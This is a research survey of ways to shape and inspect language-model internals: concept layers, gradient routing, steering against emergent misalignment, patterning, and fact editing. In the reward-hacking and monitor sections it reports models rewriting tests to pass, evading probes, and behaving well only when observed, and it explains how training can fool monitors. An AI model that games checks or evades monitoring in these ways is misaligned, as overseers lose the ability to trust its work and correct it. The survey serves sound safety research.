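Some designers want each expert as a whole to have a single meaning. One such design is Monet (Park, Ahn, Kim and Kang, 2025), a "mixture of monosemantic experts" cited in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026). Even if Monet succeeded perfectly, researchers would have to work out after training what each expert means, and match up the meanings again for every successor model.

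### Choosing the names first

Concept layers reverse that order, because designers choose the concepts before they train the model. In the original concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the network scores a list of concepts and another computes the answer from those scores alone. A model that rates film reviews might give "praises the acting" a score of 0.9. With a weight of 2, that concept would add 1.8 points to the rating.

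A short list of concepts is enough for a narrow task. Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT define concepts, such as sport, business and technology, for sorting news articles and reviews. A general language model needs far more. Backpack language models, from Hewitt and colleagues (2023), replace named concepts with several "sense vectors" for each token. The model predicts from a weighted sum of these vectors. An ordinary transformer computes the weights from the surrounding text, but each token's vectors stay the same in every context.

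The company Guide Labs has built the largest concept layer so far. It released its model, which has 8 billion weights, in February 2026 and described it in *Steerling-8B* (2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) later published the technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. All the figures for the model come from the company itself.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in missing tokens and writes in blocks of 64, with the tokens inside a block appearing in any order. The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible tokens. One small network reads the transformer's output vector h and computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of more than 33,000 named concepts. Another does this for roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts, whose meanings the model develops in training. Each concept also has a vector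 of its own, and the layer adds these up:

h̄ = Σ_i k_i K_i + Σ_j u_j U_j + ε

Here k_i and u_j are the activations of the named and unnamed concepts, K_i and U_j are their vectors, and ε is the residual, the part of h̄ that the two sums don't reproduce. A token's score is the dot product of h̄ with that token's vector, so it splits into the same parts. Suppose "state elections" has an activation of 0.5 and its vector has a dot product of 4 with the vector for "ballot". The concept adds 2 points to the score of "ballot", and setting its activation to zero while holding the other terms fixed removes exactly those 2 points.

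The names come from Atlas, an automated pipeline. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, and further steps grouped the tags into concepts. Another model then labelled the training text of about 11 billion passages. To test the names, people rated from 1 to 5 how well possible names fitted the words most characteristic of a concept. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and deliberately wrong but related names 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the concepts make sense to people, though it tests the labels on the data and not the units in the trained model.

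The training objective rewards each named unit for agreeing with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines a unit's activations k_t over the hidden tokens as 1 − Π(1 − k_t), the chance that the concept appears at least once. Activations of 0.5 and 0.2 on two tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

### Ways around the names

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful if it correctly predicts the effect of changing a unit, and semantically faithful if the unit's name correctly describes what the unit contains. Suppose a unit called "sports" also carries information about gender, which is known as concept leakage. Changing the unit would still alter the output by exactly the predicted amount, but its name would leave out gender.

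Leakage can arise because the model is also trained to predict text. If extra information helps with prediction, training may store it in the precise value of an activation. To discourage this, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's activations with the correct labels during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They phased this out in the next stage, since no labels are available when the model is in use.

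Information can also bypass the named concepts through the residual, although Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes the layer as forcing "every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The residual is defined as h minus the two sums, so when the model runs, the three parts always add up to h, the same vector an ordinary model would have used. One could write any vector this way, with any set of directions, by calling the remainder a residual. The decomposition is meaningful because of the training, which sometimes drops the residual at random and pushes the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones miss.

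Guide Labs describes the residual as a small correction term in its software documentation. But removing it from a smaller model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 36% to 31%. The company kept the residual because of such losses.

Unnamed concepts are the third route. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction the concept layer accounts for by comparing the absolute sizes of the contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual. The layer's share was 87.6% after the middle stage of training and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions, but this counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contributed 1 point, the unnamed ones 7 and the residual 1, the layer would score 89% even though the named concepts accounted for only 11%.

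Training also penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts, so that the model doesn't store the same information twice. The penalty detects only linear relationships. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has zero covariance with its square, even though it completely determines that square. Even by this measure, the overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 in the last stage.

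In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, one commenter objected that aligning units with labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts don't affect its decisions. The commenter called this the "Most Forbidden Technique", meaning training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. The objection is overstated if it implies that the units do nothing, because they contribute to every score, though those contributions can be small. But once training has rewarded units for matching labels, a match is no longer independent evidence of what the network is doing.

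### Steering through a named unit

A model with a vector for each concept should be easy to steer, and Madsen and colleagues tested this near the end of pretraining. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, they added the concept's vector to activations in the transformer's later layers. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. They combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

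| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than naming them in a prompt, but produced much worse text. It also failed on less frequent concepts, with roughly a third never activating at any strength. The architecture makes this failure possible because the vector K_i, which determines what a concept adds to the output, has separate weights from the network that computes the concept's activation k_i. Adding K_i to the transformer's activations therefore does not necessarily increase k_i.

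Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the model to respond to steering. In four short phases, they added a concept's vector at the tokens that expressed it, then rewarded the model for activating the concept's unit and for choosing words typical of the concept. In a controlled comparison with less training, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and left the benchmark scores the researchers checked almost unchanged. So steering came to depend partly on this extra training, which a successor model would also need.

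To suppress a concept, the developers also lower the scores of words that its vector favours. They now leave the words it disfavours alone, because subtracting the vector's full effect raised those words' scores. For a concept about publishing, this made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents suppression as a way to fix harmful outputs, such as instructions for explosive devices. This demonstrates control over particular outputs, but a model might still convey the same content in words that the concept's vector doesn't favour.

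### What small models predicted

Guide Labs claims that its concept layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the layer. The layer's share of the weights falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million weights to 4% in Steerling-8B.

The fitted curves do not match the claim exactly. In both families, the models with concept layers improved faster with compute than the models without, so extending the curves would eventually put the interpretable models ahead. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to the concept library overwhelming the smallest models. That is plausible, but it makes the small models a doubtful guide to how much concept layers would reduce performance at much larger scales.

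Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size from other companies averaged 57.8%. The others used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, which favours them. But LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored 61.8%, and Guide Labs' own summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), estimates that it used only about twice as much compute as Steerling. Among models trained to follow instructions, the gap was wider, with Steerling at 33.6% and five others averaging 45.4%. The models also differ in their data, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of the concept layer.

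The small runs also provide a rare test of whether measures of interpretability can be forecast. A curve based on compute predicted that Steerling's concept vectors would score 3.87 out of 5 for favouring words that match their names, and they scored 3.77. Forecasts were less accurate for the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which was 1.55. A curve based on compute predicted 2.16, and one that treated model size and amount of data separately predicted 0.62, even though it fitted the small models better.

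During pretraining, the developers gradually raised the share of tokens they hid from the model from around 20% to around 80%. In tests on small models, this worked slightly better than hiding a random share. But in the full run of 1.2 trillion tokens, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked midway and then fell by about a quarter. Late in the run, the named and unnamed concepts also became entangled, which the small tests had not shown. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to hiding so many tokens, and the second also to the reduced use of correct labels. Training on another 150 billion tokens with a revised recipe recovered the lost knowledge and some of the separation between named and unnamed concepts.

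### The same name in the next model

Different training runs produce different mechanisms, and Madsen and colleagues regard a shared set of concept names as an answer to this problem. They write that different runs will still yield different weights, but the list of concepts and the method of calculating their contributions will stay fixed. Their argument rests on the design and doesn't require comparing two trained models.

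The labels of the named units would carry over to a second Steerling. The unit for "state elections", for example, would have the same place in the list and learn from the same labelled passages. But an unnamed unit could represent one thing in the first model and something unrelated in the second.

Naming a unit doesn't determine how the model computes its value. That computation runs through the whole transformer, and training constrains it no more than in any other model. Suppose the safety team from earlier trained two models, each with a unit named "deception". The unit might respond to words such as "lie" and "trick" in one model and to stories about betrayal in the other. If each unit matched the labels on 95% of passages, the two could still differ from each other on as many as 10%. They might differ far more on text unlike anything in training. Both would also learn any mistakes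 made by the model that wrote the labels.

Agreement with the labels is hard to judge from the published average error of 0.002 per concept. Almost every concept is absent from almost every passage, so even a poor detector would have a low error. If a passage contained 10 of 33,000 concepts on average, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same 10-in-33,000 chance would have an error of about 0.003.

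A fixed label is still useful because the team would know which unit to test in each successor without searching for it, and could write the tests in advance. But it would have to rerun them on each model. Madsen and colleagues are similarly limited in what they claim. They guarantee certain kinds of explanation but do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

Outsiders can examine the existing model more easily than they can train another. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, June 2026) announced a platform that runs the instruction-following version of Steerling-8B and is available by invitation as a research preview. Guide Labs' software release lets people run the original model but doesn't include the training code, so the company could most easily compare the same named units across two seeds.

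## Guiding which mechanisms form during training

Developers can also keep an ordinary transformer and intervene in how it learns. They can choose which weights each example updates, alter the network's activations during training, or change the training data.

### Routing updates to chosen weights

Training works out how to adjust each weight by passing an error signal backwards through the network, from the output to the early layers. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask on the way. Cloud and colleagues define the routed derivative of the loss L at a node v as:

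D(v) = Σ_u α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum covers every node u that v feeds into, and researchers choose the masks α separately for each example. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, the network learns nothing through that connection from that example. The masks don't change the forward calculation, so the whole network still helps produce each answer, but only part of it learns from that example.

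In one test, the researchers trained a model with 303 million weights on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the training signal in the middle layers through every number in the residual stream except one. After training, that number was most closely aligned with "California", followed by tokens they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". Raising the number made the model write about California. The researchers had chosen the number's position and its main concept, and training had added related concepts.

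To remove a capability, a designer can add spare neurons to a network, route the unwanted material to them and delete them after training. Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the neurons clearly also supported other capabilities.

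The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage, and retrained it on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge came back. The loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology and only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The gap was nearly as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, which suggests that the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

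### When the labels miss something

If developers could label all the unwanted data, they could leave it out. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing is more useful when labels are incomplete, because of an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled examples builds features in the assigned region. Those features also respond to similar, unlabelled examples and help predict them, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less from them.

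They tested this on small models trained on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland as unwanted, which was a fifth of the data. When they labelled only some of the unwanted stories, routing removed more of the unwanted ability than filtering out the labelled stories did, on average over at least five training runs. When they labelled all of them, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the models worse at the remaining stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

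Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Several of them work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme. Their method reserves a few attention heads and neurons for the unwanted material and treats each example according to its label:

| Example | Forward calculation | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
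| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The training in the second row prepares the model to work without the reserved weights, which the developers will later delete. The method also blocks updates directly at the weights, whereas the earlier version blocked the signal passing between layers. Blocking that signal disturbed learning elsewhere and still let unwanted data change some of the supposedly protected weights.

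Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They measured leakage by comparing the result with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. So the leakage was about 0.7%, whereas filtering would by definition leak 100% of the text it missed.

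Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is the most encouraging result for a safety team, because it suggests that confinement could improve in a larger successor. But a trend over an eightfold range is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. An automatic classifier assigned each article one topic, so the labels contained natural errors, and the model could still learn some biology from articles on medicine or chemistry. At any given level of performance on other topics, the masked model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Shilov and colleagues estimate the overhead at 5% to 6% of the computing power. Their results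 are averages over three runs.

The knowledge of biology was also hard to restore. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps of retraining to reach the level of an unfiltered model. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 50. These tests measure how well a model predicts text about biology, so they don't show whether it could help someone do anything dangerous. A user could also give the model the missing information in a prompt.

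*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules around a shared core, so that a developer could offer the same model with different sets of capabilities. Labels on the data determine which module learns from each example, so every module has a known subject from the start, unlike the experts in an ordinary mixture of experts. A safety team could reserve the same module for the same subject in every later model, though it would still have to measure how much of that subject the core had also learned.

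### Routing away reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by rewriting the test that checks the answer. Developers can penalise the reward hacking that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

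Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to decide which neurons each attempt updates, without changing the score. They add two sets of neurons to a finished model, train only those, and delete one set after training. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the set that will be deleted, while the others update both.

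They tried this with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on number puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the test that checked it, and it could cheat in three ways. The monitor detected only one of these, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but deleted a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts. With routing, it cheated in an average of 1.6% of attempts across eight seeds, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also solved more puzzles honestly than it had at the start. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the same neurons were deleted.

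There is another possible explanation besides confinement. During training, the full model could already earn its reward with the trick that the monitor detected, so there was little pressure to learn the other two, and they never became established. Ward and colleagues point out that this can't account for another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of recorded programming attempts. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When later prompted to cheat, the routed model did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. But this experiment used one seed per method, and without the prompt, most methods had similarly low cheating rates.

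Absorption might explain the second result, but the evidence for it is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text still mostly changed the reserved weights when the masks were turned off. Ward and colleagues did not find as clear a separation in exploratory runs on very small tasks. If researchers don't know why routing works on unlabelled examples, they have less reason to trust it to work in a different future system.

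The removable neurons had at least learned something more general than a single way to cheat. On programming problems, the full model cheated in about 40% of attempts, mostly by copying the expected answers into its code, which had not been possible in the number puzzles. Deleting the neurons reduced this to 10%, close to the original model's rate. However, these problems used nearly the same prompt format as the puzzles. In four of five versions with a less similar format, the full model cheated about as often as the original, and deleting the neurons made it slightly worse at the task.

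Routing can also fail because it leaves the reward unchanged. If the full model learns to cheat every time, it never produces an honest solution to learn from. Routing also isn't always better than simpler methods. One of these is inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model to misbehave during training and leave the instruction out afterwards. It did as well as routing when Ward and colleagues made cheating possible on only half of the puzzles.

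### Removing or supplying a direction

Gradient routing determines where a network can learn something, while other methods try to influence what it learns by altering its activations during fine-tuning. The main test case for these other methods is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws have suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions. Several research groups have found directions in models' activations that correspond to this change.

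Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes such a direction while the model is learning. If d is a vector of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, the method replaces each activation vector h with:

h − (h · d) d

If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), removing the component of h along d leaves (0, 4). The layers that follow can't use the 3, so making it larger doesn't reduce the training loss. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) groups the method with gradient routing as a way to stop a model from generalising in unwanted ways. The method depends on finding the right direction. If the network also represents the concept along a second direction, or can learn to, fine-tuning may use that one instead.

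Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues (2025), adds a persona vector, the direction that represents an unwanted character trait, instead of removing it. To obtain the vector for "evil", researchers have a model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, then subtract the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers can automate this from just a description of the trait. They add α times the vector to one layer's activations during fine-tuning and stop when training ends.

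This can work because the added vector supplies the shift that training would otherwise produce. Suppose a model starts at 0 on the evil direction and would fit the bad data best at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning would push it towards 5. If researchers add 5 during training, the model can fit the data without changing, and it is still at 0 when they remove the vector. If they add 8, training would tend to push the model towards −3.

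Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering independently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without the evil vector. They then measured the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions in the same field as the training data:

| Training data | General, unsteered | General, steered | Same field, unsteered | Same field, steered |
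|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering reduced general misalignment by about 97% on average, and the answers became more coherent. But on three of the four datasets, it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback because they wanted to block only the spread to other topics. The vector achieved this on the code data. Each figure comes from a single run, although Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern.

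In reinforcement learning, preventative steering failed badly. Averaged over three seeds, ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%, while training with a weak evil vector left it at 66% and training with a stronger one lowered it to 38%. One possible reason is that the model learns from its own attempts, and the vector may make those attempts worse. Ward and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-8B, where steering reduced reward hacking without eliminating it and the model solved fewer puzzles than with routing. All of these tests used Qwen models, so it is unclear whether the method would do as well in another model family.

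Kaczér and colleagues did nearly as well without intervening on the activations. They added harmless data to the fine-tuning, choosing examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than the original model did. Adding 5% reduced general misalignment by about 94% and left the narrow behaviour intact.

### Choosing data to select an algorithm

Patterning also works through the data, but it aims at a particular internal structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, begin by measuring susceptibilities, which describe how much some internal quantity would respond if a training example counted slightly more. If dh is a small change in the weighting of the data and χ is the table of susceptibilities, the predicted internal change is:

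dμ = χ dh

To get a desired dμ, they solve this equation in reverse, choosing the smallest dh that is predicted to produce it.

They first applied this to induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. In a two-layer model with 3 million weights, they used susceptibilities to identify tokens that repeat an earlier pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat". They then trained four new models at each of several weightings of these tokens. When the tokens counted for nothing, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed earlier, and there were often three instead of one or two. Removing the tokens also changed how the models responded to other patterns, including numbers and parts of words.

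The second experiment tested whether data could determine which of two algorithms a network learns. Small transformers had to judge whether a sequence of brackets was valid. They could check that the brackets open and close in a proper order (the nested rule), or only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly because it left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order. The researchers then tested the networks on these sequences. A network with the nested rule rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that only compares the totals accepts them and scores close to 0.

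Wang and Murfet draw on a theory in which learning favours the simpler of two equally accurate solutions. It measures complexity by a number λ, which is lower when more of the weights can vary without increasing the error. With n training examples, the odds in favour of solution A over solution B are roughly:

n^(λ_B − λ_A)

If B's λ is higher by 0.5 and there are 10,000 examples, the odds are about 100 to 1 against B. A designer could therefore discourage a solution by adding data that makes that solution more complex. The theory describes an idealised form of learning, and it is still a hypothesis that ordinary training behaves the same way.

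The researchers used 30 networks that had learned one rule, the other, or something in between to look for sequences that affected the two rules differently. One type, such as "(())))", was valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such a sequence, so its label doesn't favour either, but the researchers predicted from their measurements that adding more of this type would raise the complexity of the nested rule.

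They then trained 100 networks on the enriched data, using ten seeds and ten data orderings. Networks trained on the original data had an average test score of 0.31 and learned different rules. Those trained on the enriched data averaged 0.004, and all 100 learned to compare the totals. This is unusually strong evidence, though from a toy task, that a designer's choice of training data, not the seed, can determine which algorithm a network learns.

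Favouring the nested rule was harder. The researchers added sequences such as "))(())", meant to make comparing the totals more complex. The average score rose only to 0.50, so the seed and the order of the data still mattered a great deal. The measured complexity instead fell for both rules, and much more for the nested one, so the intervention had worked for a different reason than intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the equation, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may break down for changes of this size.

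Patterning would be difficult to apply to a system that doesn't exist yet, because the researchers needed networks that had already learned each rule before they could choose the data. A safety team worried about an algorithm that appears only in larger models would have nothing to measure until it had trained one of those models. Measuring susceptibilities also takes a lot of computing power, and Wang and Murfet have not tried the method on models with more than a few million weights.

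### When training changes what a measurement means

The main objection to using internal measurements in training is that training can change the measurement without changing the behaviour. Suppose a model's tendency to deceive depends on x + y, and a probe reads only x. The model starts with x = 3 and y = 0, so the probe works well. If training penalises x but still rewards deception, it can move the model to x = 0 and y = 3. The probe then reads zero, but the model is as deceptive as before.

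*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) suggests that whether probes can still detect toxicity after probe-based training depends on the training method. When the researchers used probes in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, separate probes still detected toxicity accurately afterwards, but they did much worse after similar training based on an ordinary toxicity classifier. When the researchers added a probe penalty to fine-tuning on toxic text, the model partly evaded the probes.

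New probes trained afterward regained high accuracy, so the information was still present and readable. This helps teams that can retrain their monitors, but not teams that want to keep using an old one. The result also doesn't show that the model had improved, because the researchers could not tell whether it had stopped reasoning in toxic ways or had only stopped expressing toxicity that it still represented internally.

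Behavioural tests don't fully show whether a safeguard has prevented or removed misalignment, because a model may behave badly only in situations the tests leave out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common safeguards can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it, so that it appears only in particular contexts. It didn't test preventative steering, which it describes as uncommon in commercial training. The low rates that Kaczér and colleagues found with the evil vector came from eight general questions, each in three formats, so they can't rule out a similar problem.

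One response is to keep the measurement out of the objective. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent trained to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts in a small grid. They could see which one it reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. When they penalised the agent for reaching ghosts in the observed episodes, it learned to avoid ghosts in those episodes and seek out nearby ones in the rest. With gradient routing, they instead sent what the agent learned about diamonds and ghosts to different parts of the network, then used only the diamond part. With labels for 5% of episodes, this did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

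The same reasoning applies to the monitor that Ward and colleagues used on the number puzzles. The full model got no more reward for undetected cheating than for detected cheating, so it gained nothing by evading the monitor. But in their experiments on smaller models, they also penalised flagged cheating in a minority of the updates, to keep the model competent without its removable neurons. This reintroduced a little of the pressure to evade the monitor that routing is meant to avoid.

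Concept ablation and preventative steering don't reward a model for a low reading either, but they probably differ in how much they encourage evasion. If ablation removes a concept that would have helped the model fit the data, training can still reduce the error by rebuilding that concept along another direction. Preventative steering supplies the concept, so rebuilding it would reduce the error less.

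Another reply is to use the measurement only to choose the data before training starts, as Wang and Murfet did. They never penalized their networks based on susceptibilities, so training did not reward distorting those measurements, and they judged the result by how the networks answered the missing bracket sequences. But they hope eventually to adjust the data repeatedly during training. A developer who kept whichever adjustments improved the measured values could end up selecting for networks in which the measurement had become misleading.

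## Editing and steering trained models

Developers can also change a model after training by editing its weights, which changes it permanently, or by steering it, which means altering its activations while it runs. People may take a successful change as evidence for any of three separate claims: that the altered component affects the behaviour, that it is the mechanism behind the behaviour, or that the same change would work in another model. The safety team from earlier could fix its current model knowing only that a component affects the behaviour, but would need to know much more to reuse the fix in a successor.

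### Locating a fact

The best-known edits to weights change facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact such as which city contains the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
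2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token and one layer.

If the third run brings back "Seattle", the restored activations carry information about the fact. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%.

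Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP layers contributed much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream.

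### Rewriting a fact

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in one of those MLP layers as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk, the value, holds what the layer retrieves about it. To find k, the method averages the layer's activations over texts in which different random words come before the subject's name. It then searches for a new value v that makes the model give the desired answer while changing as little as possible how the model continues "Space Needle is a". In simplified form, the edited matrix is:

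W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and k is (1, 1). The layer returns (2, 1). If v is (4, 1), the update adds 1 to both numbers in the first row, and k now returns (4, 1). A key at right angles to k, such as (1, −1), still returns (2, −1). But the output for (1, 0), which partly resembles k, changes from (2, 0) to (3, 0), so an edit can also change the outputs for similar subjects. The full formula reduces this effect by accounting for the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text.

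The update is rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts. For each one, they checked whether the model preferred the new answer in the original wording and in other wordings, and whether it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects:

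| GPT-2 XL | New answer, same wording | New answer, other wordings | Right answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several contexts, while its description of Robert Millikan, another physicist, stayed the same. However, ROME changes a fact in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

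ROME also handles only one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates thousands of edits together and spreads them over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT allows small errors and minimises their total. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts into layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The model answered 96.7% of them correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they inserted the same facts one by one with ROME, the model answered only 21.0% correctly and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

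MEMIT is less reliable when edits arrive one after another, as corrections to a model in use probably would. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as such edits accumulated in GPT-J, the model did steadily worse on subjects similar to the edited ones. It also lost some earlier edits, though with ROME it lost almost three times as many.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

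In tests on 652 facts that GPT-J had right, Hase and colleagues found little support for the assumption that a fact is best edited in the layer where tracing finds it. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

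Those two percentages probably overstate the case against tracing, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

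Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit to one layer may override what several others contribute. Tracing could therefore correctly locate a fact and still be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

Later work mostly supports them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that reached the same result in more models, and proposes choosing layers by their gradients instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between tracing scores and editing success depends on the model. It was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, another diffusion model.

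The traced location can also change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence began. Even so, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes causal tracing as a widely used way to decide where to edit.

### Successful edits at random locations

A location might still seem special if an edit there works almost perfectly. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. It started from an existing method that picks the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a vector to the output of each. This made the model's answers more truthful, while applying the same method to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. That difference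 looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

However, the vectors came from a simple average and might have suited some heads better than others. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best change they could find for each set of heads. It worked about as well at the 16 chosen heads as fine-tuning across all the heads, but it often worked just as well at the 16 random heads. They then tried 24 randomly picked heads, one at a time. For five of these, changing that head alone was as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

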